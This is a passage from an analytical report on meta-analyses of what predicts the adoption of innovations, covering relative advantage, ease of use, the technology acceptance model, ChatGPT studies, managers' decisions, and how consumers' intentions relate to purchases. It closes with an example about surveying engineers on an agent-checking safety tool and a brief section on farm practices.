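All three attributes are less strongly linked to use than to intention, by .15 to .22. One likely reason is common-method bias, since people usually rate a technology and state their intention in the same questionnaire. Another is that a lack of time or an employer's veto, for example, can stop people from doing what they intend.

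The two meta-analyses differ partly because Blut and colleagues corrected for measurement error as well as sampling error. If a typical scale has a reliability of .85, their correlations would be about 15 percent lower without the correction for measurement error. The correlations with use would then be about .39 for relative advantage, .31 for ease of use and .37 for compatibility, close to those of Weigel and colleagues. The correlations with intention would still be clearly higher.

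Ease of use predicts adoption more reliably in this larger set of studies. Its 80 percent credibility interval runs from .24 to .78 for intention, across 781 samples, and from .09 to .64 for use, across 258, so neither interval includes zero. Ease of use still ranks behind the other two attributes, but the 2022 figures do not support the idea that its link with adoption is uniquely unreliable.

Blut and colleagues found that sampling and measurement error explain only about 4 percent of the variation in how strongly relative advantage and ease of use correlate with intention. Nearly all the rest reflects differences in people, technologies and methods. How much an attribute matters in a particular setting therefore remains uncertain, even with the extra data.

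### The technology acceptance model and the indirect effect of complexity

The technology acceptance model may explain why ease of use ranks behind relative advantage in both meta-analyses. Fred Davis developed the model in a 1986 dissertation and published it in 1989. It explains people's acceptance of a technology by two perceptions. *Perceived usefulness* is how much a person thinks the technology improves their performance, and *perceived ease of use* is how little effort they think it takes.

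In Davis's model, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use both improve a person's attitude to a technology, which leads them to intend to use it and then to use it. Ease of use also improves attitude indirectly, by making the technology seem more useful. For example, someone who can search a database without looking up the commands gets more done in an hour.

Researchers have tested the model many times. Ma and Liu, in *The Technology Acceptance Model*, describe the findings before their meta-analysis as mixed in statistical significance, direction and size. The second part of *Technology acceptance*, another meta-analysis, covers 569 findings from 95 studies and notes that the field relies heavily on intentions and self-reported use.

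The correlation between complexity and adoption includes both direct and indirect effects, so it isn't weak because much of the effect is indirect. If a simpler database attracts users partly because it saves them time, that part counts towards the correlation between simplicity and adoption. The indirect part is removed only when a researcher adds usefulness to the same regression, which compares people who find the database equally useful. Ease of use can then look unimportant even if it has a large total effect. Weigel and colleagues pooled correlations, so their -.28 still includes the indirect effect.

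The indirect route can lower the correlation for a different reason. If ease of use affects adoption only through usefulness, its correlation with adoption is the correlation of ease with usefulness multiplied by the correlation of usefulness with adoption. Because the first of these is below 1, ease of use must correlate more weakly with adoption than usefulness does. For example, if the first is .50 and the second is .42, the value Weigel and colleagues found for relative advantage, the product is .21.

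Weigel and colleagues found a correlation of .28, ignoring the sign. If the whole link ran through usefulness, the correlation would be .50 × .42, or .21, so some of the link would be direct. The usual formula gives a direct part of (.28 - .21) / (1 - .50²), or .09. The remaining .19, about two thirds of the total, would run through usefulness. Weigel and colleagues did not collect correlations between the attributes, so these figures depend on the assumed correlation of .50. With a correlation of .30, the indirect share would be 40 percent, and with .70 the whole link would be indirect.

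The figures from Blut and colleagues suggest that ease of use has a larger direct effect on intention. If ease of use affected intention only through usefulness, the correlation between ease and usefulness would have to be .80, which is ease's correlation with intention (.51) divided by usefulness's (.64). That is very high for two perceptions that are supposed to be distinct. A direct test needs a study that reports all three correlations, and recent research on generative AI provides one.

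### ChatGPT

Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*, pooled 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. They began with 293 English-language articles from business, management and accounting, and removed those that lacked usable statistics or were not specifically about ChatGPT. The outcome was intention to use ChatGPT.

Perceived usefulness correlates with intention at .56 across 29 results (95 percent confidence interval .50 to .62), and perceived ease of use correlates with it at .49 across 23 results (.41 to .56). These correspond to relative advantage and complexity, the only two of Rogers's attributes that Santini and colleagues covered. Their other predictors were the credibility of the system (.60), attitude (.58), enjoyment (.52) and social influence (.50).

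Santini and colleagues do not report credibility intervals, but their confidence intervals and numbers of results allow a rough estimate. In the middle 80 percent of settings, the true correlation with intention runs from about .35 to .77 for usefulness and from about .26 to .72 for ease of use. Here too, ease of use correlates less strongly than usefulness, but its interval is entirely above zero.

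The 2014 analysis also gives the correlations among the predictors, which makes it possible to test the indirect route. Here the correlation with intention is .54 for usefulness and .47 for ease, slightly lower than above, and the correlation between ease and usefulness is .53. If ease worked only through usefulness, its correlation with intention would be .53 × .54, or .29, much lower than the actual .47. The same formula as before splits this .47 into a direct part of .26 and an indirect part of .21.

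For ChatGPT, then, a little under half of the link between ease of use and intention could be indirect, through usefulness. This indirect link is a good reason to expect ease of use to come second, but it can't be the only link, because ease of use would then be much further behind usefulness than it is.

Even this estimate of the indirect part may be too high. People who trust or enjoy ChatGPT may rate it as both easy and useful, so the two ratings could correlate even if neither affects the other. Controlling for credibility, enjoyment and social influence reduces the correlation between ease and usefulness from .53 to .21. The direct part could also be partly an artifact of the same respondents rating everything. Only an experiment that makes a tool easier for some people and not for others could distinguish these possibilities.

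Santini and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model to the same relationships, but its results are hard to reconcile with their correlations. The model's direct effects on attitude are .39 for ease and .35 for usefulness. Combined with the correlation of .53 between ease and usefulness, these effects imply a correlation of about .58 between ease and attitude, but the paper reports .42. The simple split above avoids this inconsistency because it uses only the reported correlations, though any errors in those correlations would still affect it.

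Weigel and colleagues advise chief information officers that reducing a system's complexity may do little to increase employees' intention to adopt it, and that explaining its value is likely to work better. Their data only weakly support this advice. A correlation of -.28 is not negligible, and a pooled correlation cannot show what happens when a company simplifies a system or explains it better. If simplicity makes a tool more useful, simplifying it also increases its value.

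The ChatGPT studies have two other limits as a guide to design. Most of them date from soon after the product's release in November 2022, and Santini and colleagues warn that they may reflect early curiosity more than settled habits. They also cover only one product, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT spread quickly because it needs no installation and is easy to try.

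## Managers in organizations: 165 studies pooled in 2017

Weigel and colleagues pooled data on consumers choosing mobile banking with data on managers choosing software for a whole company. Managers' choices differ because they spend the company's money, and often somebody else has to use what they choose. Vagnani and Volpe (2017), in *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*, covered only organizations. They collected 986 correlations from 165 works published between 1995 and 2015, with a combined sample of 31,626.

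The 2017 meta-analysis also excluded studies of what happens after adoption, such as satisfaction with a system or its effect on profits. But it counted actual adoption, the intention to adopt and the expectation of adopting as one outcome.

The typical study surveyed about 200 firms at a single point in time, with a response rate of 31 percent. The median firm had 100 employees, and about 86 percent of respondents were top managers. Two thirds of the studies concerned technical systems such as computer-aided design, e-commerce or the software that runs a company's accounts and stock. The results therefore mostly describe how heads of small or medium-sized firms decide whether to buy a computer system, and are much less informative about the engineers who would work with it.

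Only 5 percent of the studies covered more than one technology, so this is again evidence about which managers adopt a given innovation rather than which innovations managers choose.

### The pooled correlations

The table gives each attribute's average correlation with adoption, first weighted by sample size and then also corrected for measurement error. For relative advantage, the average reliability is .87 for the ratings and .89 for the adoption measures, so the corrected correlation is .34 / √(.87 × .89), or .39.

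| Attribute | Correlations | Combined sample | Weighted average | Corrected average | 80% credibility interval (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 153 | 30,414 | .34 | .39 | .12 to .66 |
| Compatibility | 68 | 14,301 | .31 | .36 | .09 to .63 |
| Complexity | 90 | 19,685 | -.28 | -.33 | -.61 to -.05 |
| Observability | 22 | 4,605 | .25 | .30 | .08 to .52 |
| Trialability | 20 | 4,328 | .10 | .11 | -.04 to .26 |

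Vagnani and Volpe call the first three attributes "salient," using a cutoff of .30, and note that Tornatzky and Klein had named the same three. The cutoff is arbitrary. Observability's corrected average is .30, with a margin of error of about .07, so these data cannot show whether it is a weaker predictor than complexity. Trialability is clearly weaker than the rest.

The intervals in the last column are estimates, because the article gives a single number for each credibility interval instead of two endpoints. For relative advantage that number is .42, which must be half the width of a 95 percent interval, since the spread between studies reported in the article's table gives a half-width of about .41. The 95 percent interval would then run from -.03 to .81. The last column converts these figures to 80 percent intervals, the kind Weigel and colleagues used. Only the interval for trialability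 includes zero, whereas in their analysis only the one for complexity did.

Sampling error accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in the correlations for relative advantage, and no more than 27 percent for any attribute. Most of the remaining variation comes from differences between firms, technologies and research methods. In an extreme case, Kurnia and colleagues found that small Malaysian grocery retailers who saw more benefit in e-commerce were less likely to adopt it. They suggested that the retailers understood the benefits poorly and that other obstacles outweighed the benefits.

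Vagnani and Volpe looked for causes of variation in the links between managers' general preferences and adoption. Company size made no detectable difference. Seniority mattered for one preference, the manager's confidence that the firm had the money, time and skills to adopt. That confidence correlated with adoption at .43 in samples with more top managers and at .30 in samples with fewer. They did not do the same for the links between attributes and adoption, so their results do not explain why relative advantage matters a great deal in some studies and hardly at all in others.

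The low figure for trialability needs careful interpretation, because in three of the studies, firms that thought an innovation easy to try were significantly *less* likely to adopt it. Aubert and colleagues, who surveyed farmers about precision agriculture, suspected that the non-adopters were wrong about how easy the equipment was to try. It has many interacting parts and is hard to test, but only farmers who had bought it knew that. Vagnani and Volpe propose instead that managers who expect a difficult trial investigate more thoroughly and are persuaded to adopt. They had no data to test this, and Aubert's explanation seems more likely in surveys taken after some of the firms had decided.

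In either case, the ratings measure whether a manager believes a trial is possible, not whether the firm ran one. A correlation of .11 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a supplier gave firms a working version for a month.

### What the leading attributes explain together

Squaring the corrected correlations gives 15 percent of shared variance for relative advantage, 13 percent for compatibility and 11 percent for complexity. These shares overlap and can't be added together, because managers who see a large advantage in a system also tend to find it compatible and simple. In the published matrix, relative advantage correlates at .47 with compatibility and -.37 with complexity, and compatibility correlates at -.35 with complexity.

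The way to allow for the overlap is to find a weight for each attribute such that the three weights together reproduce all three correlations with adoption. Write *a*, *c* and *x* for the weights of relative advantage, compatibility and complexity. Each attribute's correlation with adoption is its own weight plus whatever it borrows from the other two:

- *a* + .47*c* - .37*x* = .39
- .47*a* + *c* - .35*x* = .36
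- -.37*a* - .35*c* + *x* = -.33

The weights are about .24 for relative advantage, .19 for compatibility and -.18 for complexity. So if two managers rate a system the same on compatibility and complexity, but one rates its advantage a standard deviation higher, we would expect that manager to be .24 standard deviations further towards adoption. Multiplying each weight by the attribute's correlation with adoption and adding the results gives the share of variance in adoption that the three attributes jointly explain: (.24 × .39) + (.19 × .36) + (.18 × .33), or about 22 percent.

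These weights are this report's own calculations. Vagnani and Volpe give slightly smaller ones, .21, .17 and -.15, from a statistical model of the same relationships, probably because their model used correlations not corrected for measurement error. Recalculating our weights with uncorrected correlations gives .22, .17 and -.16, and the joint share falls to 17 percent.

Adding observability and trialability to the other three attributes raises the share of variance explained only from 22 to 23 percent. Observability gets a weight of .13, and trialability's weight turns slightly negative, at -.10. I would not read much into the minus sign, because each correlation in the matrix comes from a different set of studies, and those between trialability and the other attributes rest on only nine to eleven results each.

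Vagnani and Volpe also report a coefficient of .92 for the combined effect of the three leading attributes on adoption, which they interpret as a sign of synergy. This coefficient cannot be read as an ordinary correlation, which would mean that the attributes account for 85 percent of the variance in adoption. Given the published correlation matrix, no weighted sum of the three ratings can correlate with adoption at more than .47, which corresponds to 22 percent of the variance. The coefficient also cannot be evidence of synergy, because the model had no term for the attributes in combination. Such a term is needed to test whether a large advantage counts for more when the system is also simple.

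Together, the predictors explain about a fifth of the differences between firms, which is still useful to a supplier. The rest reflects other things, including budgets, competitors, chance and errors in the model.

### Holding the manager's attitude constant

To study how a favourable rating turns into a decision, Vagnani and Volpe took three intermediate steps from the theory of planned behaviour. *Attitude* is how favourably the manager views adopting the innovation. *Norms* are the pressure the manager feels from owners, customers, competitors and others. *Perceived behavioural control* is the confidence in the firm's resources mentioned above. Attitude is the most strongly linked to adoption (.54), followed by control (.40) and norms (.38).

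They then calculated how strongly each attribute correlates with adoption among managers with the same attitude. Relative advantage correlates at .50 with attitude, so the calculation for it is

(.39 - .50 × .54) / √((1 - .50²) × (1 - .54²)) = .12 / .73 = .16.

The published results are .16 for relative advantage, .15 for compatibility and -.14 for complexity, each less than half the original correlation. Holding norms constant weakens the correlations much less, to .29, .27 and -.25 respectively.

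One interpretation, which Vagnani and Volpe favour, is that the effect works mostly through attitude. For example, a manager sees that a stock-control system would cut waste, comes to favour buying it and then buys it. If so, holding attitude constant removes most of the effect a real improvement would have, and the original .39 is the better guide to that effect.

The other reading is that the ratings partly reflect an attitude the manager already had. Suppose a manager likes the system because a competitor has one or because the salesman was charming, and therefore says that it offers advantages, fits the business and is easy to use. The ratings then correlate with adoption only because enthusiasm causes both, and making the system better or simpler might not increase sales.

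The correlations fit both readings equally well. Vagnani and Volpe took the useful precaution of excluding studies that measured attitude by asking about the innovation's expected outcomes, since those questions were nearly the same as the ones on relative advantage. This can't remove the effect of a general mood that influences every answer.

The matrix rules out the most extreme version of the second reading, in which attitude is the only thing that the ratings for relative advantage and compatibility have in common. In that case they would correlate at about .23 (.50 × .45), but they correlate at .47. Something else must account for about half of the correlation, perhaps that a system that fits the business really is more useful, or that the questions resemble each other.

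Attitude alone explains 29 percent of the variance in adoption, and adding the three attributes raises this only to 33 percent, again by this report's arithmetic. A supplier who wants to predict which firms will buy could therefore ask a single question about attitude. A designer deciding what to change still needs the attributes, because knowing whether managers like an innovation doesn't show how to improve it.

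Complexity may also discourage adoption by lowering managers' confidence. Complexity's correlation falls from -.33 to -.19 when perceived behavioural control is held constant. Some managers may accept that a complicated system is worth having but doubt that their staff can run it. If so, training or support from the supplier could help even if the system stayed the same.

Vagnani and Volpe also fitted models containing all these links at once, and the models fit badly. Researchers usually want an error measure called RMSEA to be below about .08 and a fit index called CFI to be above .90. The model where attributes act only through the three preferences has an RMSEA of .20 and a CFI of .77. Adding direct links from the attributes to adoption gives an RMSEA of .24 and a CFI of .75.

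The models probably fit badly because they allowed attitude and norms to be related only through the attributes. Their degrees of freedom, eight in one model and five in the other, match this set-up. It implies a correlation of about .25 between attitude and norms, but the actual correlation is .56. The printed effects are also inconsistent. For compatibility, the indirect effect of .20 and the direct effect of .05 should add up to roughly the total effect, but their sum is .25 and the printed total is .17.

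Some of the practical advice depends on this kind of modelling. Vagnani and Volpe suggest that designers can accept a moderate increase in complexity in return for more relative advantage, because advantage affects managers' preferences more strongly (.58) than complexity does (-.27). The simpler weights calculated from the matrix are much closer in size (.24 and -.18). With those weights, a feature that raised both perceived advantage and perceived complexity by one standard deviation would produce almost no net gain (.06).

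### Common-method bias

In most of these studies, one manager answered one questionnaire about both the innovation and the decision, so common-method bias may affect the correlations.

Vagnani and Volpe compared studies by question format, because too few gave the information needed to compare studies that relied on one respondent with studies that used company records or a second respondent. In a same-format study, a manager might rate both attitude and the likelihood of adoption from 1 to 7. In a different-format study, the manager might rate attitude from 1 to 7 and then state whether the firm has adopted the innovation.

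| Preference | Correlation with adoption, same format | Correlation with adoption, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | .61 | .46 |
| Norms | .43 | .32 |
| Perceived behavioural control | .44 | .39 |

The differences for attitude and norms are statistically significant, but the difference for control is not. For attitude, the shared variance falls from 37 percent to 21 percent.

Even when the two questions had different formats, the same manager answered both in the same mood, so .46 could still be too high and the bias could be larger than .15.

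It could also be too low, because a yes-or-no answer throws away information. A firm about to buy and a firm that has never considered it both answer no. If willingness to adopt follows a normal distribution and 31 percent of firms have adopted (the average in these studies), recording only yes or no would lower a correlation of .61 to about .47, even without any bias. This can't be the full explanation, since some different-format studies presumably used finer measures. Also, attitude correlates about equally with actual adoption (.55) and with intentions and expectations (.53), although adoption is the outcome most likely to be recorded as yes or no.

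Vagnani and Volpe compared formats only for attitude, norms and control, not for the attributes, so the size of the bias in the .39 for relative advantage is unknown. For example, if changing the format lowered the correlation for relative advantage in the same proportion as for attitude, and 45 percent of the results came from different-format studies, as in the full sample, the .39 would be an average of .44 in same-format studies and .33 in the others. The correlations for complexity and compatibility would presumably shrink too, so the ranking of the attributes might well stay the same even if the correlations were lower.

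In a questionnaire, the wording of the outcome can matter even more than the format. Attitude correlates at .71 with what managers *intend* to do but only at .45 with what they *expect* to happen, each based on eight results. That difference of .26 is several times larger than the gap between any two of the leading attributes. Unlike an intention, which is a commitment, an expectation also takes account of obstacles such as a board veto.

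### Studies that nobody published

Vagnani and Volpe asked for working papers and forthcoming work but accepted only journal articles, scholarly books and doctoral theses. To check whether missing unpublished studies could have biased their averages, they calculated a *file-drawer number*, which is how many missing studies with an average result of zero it would take to make the pooled correlation statistically insignificant. For relative advantage, this number is 184,144.

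It would take 184,144 unpublished surveys with a correlation of zero to make the pooled correlation indistinguishable from zero, and that many do not exist. But few people need to know whether the correlation is distinguishable from zero, since with 153 results and some 30,000 respondents even a correlation of .03 would be. A designer needs to know whether the correlation is large, and 153 missing studies of average size with a correlation of zero would halve it, from .34 to .17. For trialability, 20 such studies would halve the correlation, although its file-drawer number is 518.

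The calculation also assumes that the missing studies average exactly zero. If their average were negative, fewer would be needed. A better check is whether the published results are distributed as one would expect if no studies were missing. Vagnani and Volpe checked this with a quantile plot and saw no sign of serious bias, but they left the plot out of the article.

### Other meta-analyses of organizations

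Two other teams have pooled studies of information technology in organizations. Hameed and Counsell concluded in *Establishing relationships between innovation characteristics and it innovation adoption in orgnisations* (2014) that relative advantage, compatibility, cost, observability and trialability are strong determinants of adoption and that complexity has no association with it. The detailed figures below come from Hameed's doctoral thesis, *Adoption Process of Information Technology (IT) Innovations in Organizations* (2012), which lists the article as accepted for publication. The 2019 conference paper by Chauhan and colleagues covers 30 studies and separates adoption from intention.

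The table uses Vagnani and Volpe's averages before the correction for measurement error, which makes them easier to compare with the others. The number of correlations is in parentheses.

| Attribute | Vagnani and Volpe | Hameed | Chauhan and colleagues, adoption | Chauhan and colleagues, intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | .34 (153) | .36 (25) | .46 (16) | .31 (5) |
| Compatibility | .31 (68) | .32 (14) | .38 (29) | .37 (9) |
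| Complexity | -.28 (90) | .07, sign unclear (18) | .02 (18) | -.32 (7) |
| Observability | .25 (22) | .39 (4) | not tested | not tested |
| Trialability | .10 (20) | .36 (4) | .26 (6) | not tested |

All three meta-analyses find moderate positive links between adoption and both relative advantage and compatibility, with relative advantage slightly ahead. The order reverses for intention to adopt, but that comparison rests on only five and nine results. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the teams searched much the same literature and probably counted many of the same surveys.

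Chauhan and colleagues found that relative advantage correlated more strongly with adoption in developing countries (.48) than in developed ones (.37). They describe the .37 as insignificant and suggest that firms in rich countries, which see new technology all the time, may want a unique advantage and not just a relative one. But only three studies came from developed countries, and a correlation of .37 can easily miss significance with so few. Compatibility had enough studies in both groups, and its correlation with adoption was significant in both, at .40 in developing countries and .29 in developed ones.

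Cost is not one of Rogers's attributes, but Hameed pooled seven results for it and found a correlation of .26. The thesis calls this weak, while the later article counts cost among the strong determinants. In small organizations the correlation was .46, from three results. That is plausible, since the price of a new system takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget.

The three analyses' estimates for trialability range from .10 to .36. The highest, from Hameed, is based on the least evidence. It pools four correlations from three studies with a combined sample of 2,647. The breakdowns by subgroup imply that one survey of 1,190 people supplied two of the four correlations, one for the decision to adopt and one for implementation. That survey therefore has 90 percent of the weight, as it does in the figure for observability. Vagnani and Volpe's .10 comes from 20 results, so it deserves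 more trust, though the problem of what managers' trialability ratings mean applies to all three analyses.

In a larger follow-up, *The role of innovation type and country context* (2023), the 2019 team of Chauhan, Gupta and Goyal pooled 86 studies from 2001 to 2020. They found that relative advantage, compatibility and trialability significantly predicted both intention and adoption. This does not contradict the 2017 result, because a correlation of .10 was also significant in the 2017 study.

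The disagreement over complexity is harder to explain. Hameed found a link of .18 for the decision to adopt and -.15 for implementation, which nearly cancel in the pooled figure of .07. Hameed appears to use positive numbers for the expected result, that complexity discourages adoption. If so, firms avoid complicated systems when choosing but favour them when implementing, perhaps because a firm committed to an ambitious system works harder to make it succeed.

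The puzzling implementation result may instead come from a sign error. One study of 51 manufacturing firms enters the analysis at -.69, which by Hameed's convention would mean that the firms strongly preferred systems they found difficult. It looks more like an ordinary negative correlation between complexity and adoption whose sign nobody reversed. If the same thing happened to all the implementation results, the correct pooled figure would be -.17 in the usual notation, and the result would no longer be puzzling.

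Chauhan and colleagues explain their near-zero correlation between complexity and adoption by saying that organizations now accept complexity as a normal part of business and technology. If that were right, most of the 18 correlations should be close to zero, but they vary widely. The published heterogeneity statistic implies that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about a third, so values of -.3 and +.3 would both be common. Either complexity has opposite effects in different organizations, or some of the correlations have the wrong sign here as well.

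Vagnani and Volpe's -.28 is the best available estimate for organizations. It comes from five times as many results as either of the other two, and they state that they reversed the sign whenever a study had measured ease of use. Weigel and colleagues found the same figure in their mixture of consumers, employees and managers.

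## Consumers: what predicts intention and what predicts purchase

Most of the meta-analyses so far treat intending to adopt an innovation and adopting it as roughly the same outcome. This may do little harm for managers, since Vagnani and Volpe found that attitude correlated about equally with intention and with adoption. The distinction seems to matter more for consumers. *Generalizations on consumer innovation adoption* (Arts, Frambach and Bijmolt, 2011) analysed intention and adoption separately and found that complexity had opposite effects on the two.

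Consumers were more likely to *intend* to adopt innovations that were more complex, matched their needs better and involved less uncertainty, but they were more likely to actually adopt innovations that were less complex and had greater relative advantage. Psychological traits mattered at both stages, while demographic traits explained little. The article's abstract gives the direction of these effects but no coefficients or number of studies, so we can't tell from it how large the reversal for complexity is.

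Surprisingly, complexity attracts people at the intention stage. Technology users in the samples pooled by Blut and colleagues showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps consumers take complexity as a sign that a product can do a lot. *Communicating technological innovations* (Wagner, Baccarella and Voigt, 2017) found that a more complex presentation of an innovation can draw positive reactions from people who are at least moderately involved with the product. For example, a camera with forty settings may impress a keen photographer who hasn't yet had to use them.

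### Construal level theory

Arts and colleagues derived their predictions from *construal level theory*, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. The theory implies that people judge a distant purchase mainly by what it offers and a near one mainly by how hard it is to carry out. For example, someone who plans to switch to induction cooking next year thinks about fast, clean cooking, but once in the shop thinks about the electrician and the new pans.

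In a numerical example from Alexander's (2008) doctoral thesis on new products, *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, a consumer scores a product by subtracting its costs from its benefits. The consumer counts benefits double months before the purchase and costs double at the time of purchase.

| Product | Benefits | Costs | Score months before | Score at purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incrementally new | 1 | -1 | (2 × 1) - 1 = 1 | 1 - (2 × 1) = -1 |
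| Really new | 2 | -3 | (2 × 2) - 3 = 1 | 2 - (2 × 3) = -4 |

The two products seem equally attractive when the purchase is far off. Both become less appealing when it is time to buy, but the really new one loses much more of its appeal because it has larger drawbacks.

Lynch and Zauberman (2007), in *Construing Consumer Decision Making*, had already argued that the theory was relevant to consumer decisions. They also described the "Yes…Damn!" effect, in which people agree to time-consuming activities because they wrongly expect to be less busy later.

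The theory explains only part of what Arts and colleagues found. It fits the result that a match with needs matters for intention and low complexity for adoption. But relative advantage concerns what the product offers, so under the theory it should matter more for intention than for adoption, and the abstract mentions it only for adoption. The theory also doesn't explain why complexity would make people *more* willing to adopt, since giving difficulty no weight at all would only reduce its effect on intention to zero.

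Construal level theory itself has recently been questioned. *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project* (Keil, 2020) invited laboratories to retest it, noting signs of publication bias and a median sample of 48 people. If a study splits 48 people into two equal groups, the groups must differ by almost .6 standard deviations for the result to be significant, so if significant results are more likely to be published, the published effects will be mostly large.

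The replication, *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, randomly assigned 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions to experiments on the four types of distance. According to a social media post by nicebread (2026), distance in time raised abstraction by .08 standard deviations, compared with .92 in the original study. With a difference of .92, a randomly chosen person from the distant group would think more abstractly than one from the near group about 74 percent of the time. With .08, this falls to 52 percent, when chance alone would give 50. For social distance, the effect was -.27, the opposite of the predicted direction.

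Defenders of the theory replied in a commentary in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* that the samples included many inattentive participants, among other flaws. Inattention probably weakened the effect but is unlikely to be the main reason it was so small. If the true effect were .92 and inattentive people showed none, about nine in ten participants would have to have been inattentive to lower the average to .08.

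The replication tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, a step that comes before they weigh benefits against difficulty. People may still underrate difficulty when a purchase is far off, but construal level theory is now a weaker reason to expect this.

### Other explanations for the reversal

The reversal may reflect differences between studies rather than people changing their minds. A meta-analysis can compare intention with behaviour without following the same people, and if the two sets of results come from different studies, those studies may also cover different products and buyers.

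A meta-analysis can find that an attribute has opposite effects on intention and adoption even if everyone did what they intended, because the two effects may come from studies of different products. Suppose 60 percent of photographers who think a new camera is complicated intend to buy it, compared with 40 percent of those who think it is simple. In a separate study, 30 percent of households that think a payment card is complicated have adopted it, compared with 50 percent of those that think it is simple. A meta-analyst who takes intention from the camera survey and adoption from the card study will conclude that complexity first attracts people and then puts them off.

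The timing of the ratings could produce the same pattern. People who state an intention have usually not owned the product, whereas most studies of adoption collect ratings after the decision, when ownership may already have made the product seem simpler and better. Arts and colleagues found that low complexity and high relative advantage went with adoption. If most of their adoption studies were retrospective, ownership could partly explain both results.

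The figures from Blut and colleagues allow a rough check on whether difficulty matters more for use than for intention. If it does, ease of use should be more important for use, compared with relative advantage, than it is for intention. For intention, the correlation for ease of use is 80 percent of the one for relative advantage (.51 against .64). For use, it is 78 percent (.36 against .46), so there is no sign that difficulty matters more. The check is not decisive, because it compares different sets of studies and "use" includes people who got past the initial difficulties long ago.

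### Following the same people

Studies that follow the same people from intention to purchase avoid most of these problems. In 2004 Alexander asked 2,692 members of an online panel which of 28 communication and entertainment products they owned and which of the others they intended to acquire within six months. They intended to acquire about 10 percent of the products they did not own.

People who intended to acquire a product then rated its newness on four statements. These covered how sure they were of its benefits, how sure they were of the trade-offs, how much they would have to change their behaviour, and whether the product would let them do new things. Alexander averaged these ratings for each product, so the study compares innovations. By Rogers's count, only 1 percent of diffusion studies do this.

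Consumers were less likely to intend to get newer products. Each extra point on the newness scale (4 to 20) more than halved the odds. Flat-screen and streaming television came out in the same year, but streaming scored 2.45 points higher. In Alexander's model, the odds that a non-owner intended to get streaming television were about 15 percent of the odds for a flat screen.

Alexander then compared how often people followed through on their intention to acquire one of the twelve newest products or one of the ten least new. They were less likely to follow through on the newest products. The gap was small soon after they stated the intention and grew over the following months.

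The numerical example predicts this result, but the ratings suggest a different cause. The example assumes that really new products have both larger benefits and larger drawbacks. Across the 28 products, however, the need to change one's behaviour was unrelated to the ability to do new things (a correlation of -.04), and products with more uncertain benefits tended to score lower on new abilities (-.49). People may have failed to follow through because they had never been sure what they would gain.

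Another study in the thesis found that people who intended to buy a less novel product were more likely to plan when and where they would get it. They came across more new information about it, and their attitude towards it stayed fresh in their minds for longer. Any of these differences could widen the gap over time without a change in how people weigh benefits and costs.

In the master's thesis *Factors influencing consumers' adoption of and resistance to functional food product innovations*, Mack (2018) surveyed 316 people in Germany about a food with added health benefits and let them buy it through the survey, leaving almost no time between intention and purchase. Of the 183 who said they intended to adopt it, 67 (37 percent) bought it. Some of the others may have bought it later, so 37 percent is a minimum.

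Assuming that only people who had intended to buy the product bought it, the correlation between intention and purchase in Mack's survey is a respectable .44. Yet a company that expected all 183 people with an intention to buy would have overestimated its immediate sales by a factor of 2.7. A correlation shows whether people with stronger intentions buy more often than others, but not how many will buy.

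Following the same people also has a drawback, because asking about an intention can change what they do. On MarketingProfs, Chandon describes how three large field studies, of an online grocer, cars and personal computers, allowed for this. The researchers estimated how intentions depended on customers' demographics and past behaviour, used this to predict the intentions of both surveyed and unsurveyed customers, and compared how well the predicted intentions matched purchases in each group. They concluded that intentions predict behaviour less well than ordinary surveys suggest.

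Intentions are still useful for forecasting, especially for products people already know. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) found that combining several intention-based forecasts gave errors about a third lower than extrapolating past sales. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviewed sixty years of research and concluded that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. Some people don't buy as planned because they lose their jobs or face an expensive repair, and sometimes the product arrives late or is worse than expected.

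### Surveys about a proposed safety method

Suppose an AI developer describes a new tool to 100 of its engineers. The tool holds each action of a coding agent until a second model has checked it, and 60 engineers say they would use it. If they followed through at the rate in Mack's survey, about 22 of the 60 would use it. Mack's survey was about a health food, so its rate doesn't predict software use, but it shows how far approval can exceed use even when people can act immediately.

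A new safety method is probably more like Alexander's really new products than a familiar brand, since engineers may be unsure what it prevents and may have to change how they work. They can learn from a description that the tool stops dangerous commands, but they have to work with it to find out how often it blocks harmless ones. This is a good reason to expect them to underrate difficulty in a survey, even if construal level theory is wrong. Alexander also reports, from work with Lynch and Wang, that people within a week of acquiring a really new technology product predicted their initial use of it less accurately than buyers of more familiar products did.

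People are more reliable when they say they won't adopt something than when they say they will. Morwitz notes that people who say they don't intend to buy but then do are less common than people who say they intend to buy but don't. If forty engineers say they would not use the tool, the developer should find out why before building it.

*The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002) recommends asking people for probabilities and converting stated intentions before using them as forecasts. An engineer who says there is a 30 percent chance of using the method next month tells the designer more than one who ticks "yes". The rate for converting intentions into expected use should come from a similar method, because a rate based on familiar tools would probably be too high.

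Feurer et al. (2021) reviewed research on really new products and advise managers to design concept tests with the actual adoption decision in mind. For the tool, that could mean offering it at the end of the survey, recording who installs it, and asking those engineers again how difficult they find it after a week of real work. Leaving some teams out of the survey would show whether the questions encouraged people to install it.

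Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016) found that old habits can keep people from using a new laundry product, and that this happened least when people made the product part of their existing laundry routine. An engineer who approves of the tool and installs it may likewise go back to running the agent without it, so the designer also needs to count how many of the agent's actions the tool checks.

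## Farm practices, hospital technologies and clinical guidelines: comparing many innovations

A survey about one proposed tool cannot show whether people would have preferred a tool with different attributes. Studies that compare many innovations come closer to showing this. They are rare, but useful ones exist for farmers, hospitals and family doctors, and these record adoption or use instead of intentions.

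### Farm practices

The first researchers to study how an innovation's attributes relate to its rate of adoption worked with farmers, who face a steady supply of new seeds, sprays and machines. In a 1966 study, Fliegel and Kivlin found that farmers were quickest to accept the practices they saw as most rewarding and least risky. Rogers reports that Fliegel and Kivlin thought this unsurprising for practices that directly affect a farmer's income. The study also supports the idea that farmers adopt a practice faster if they can try it on a small scale first.

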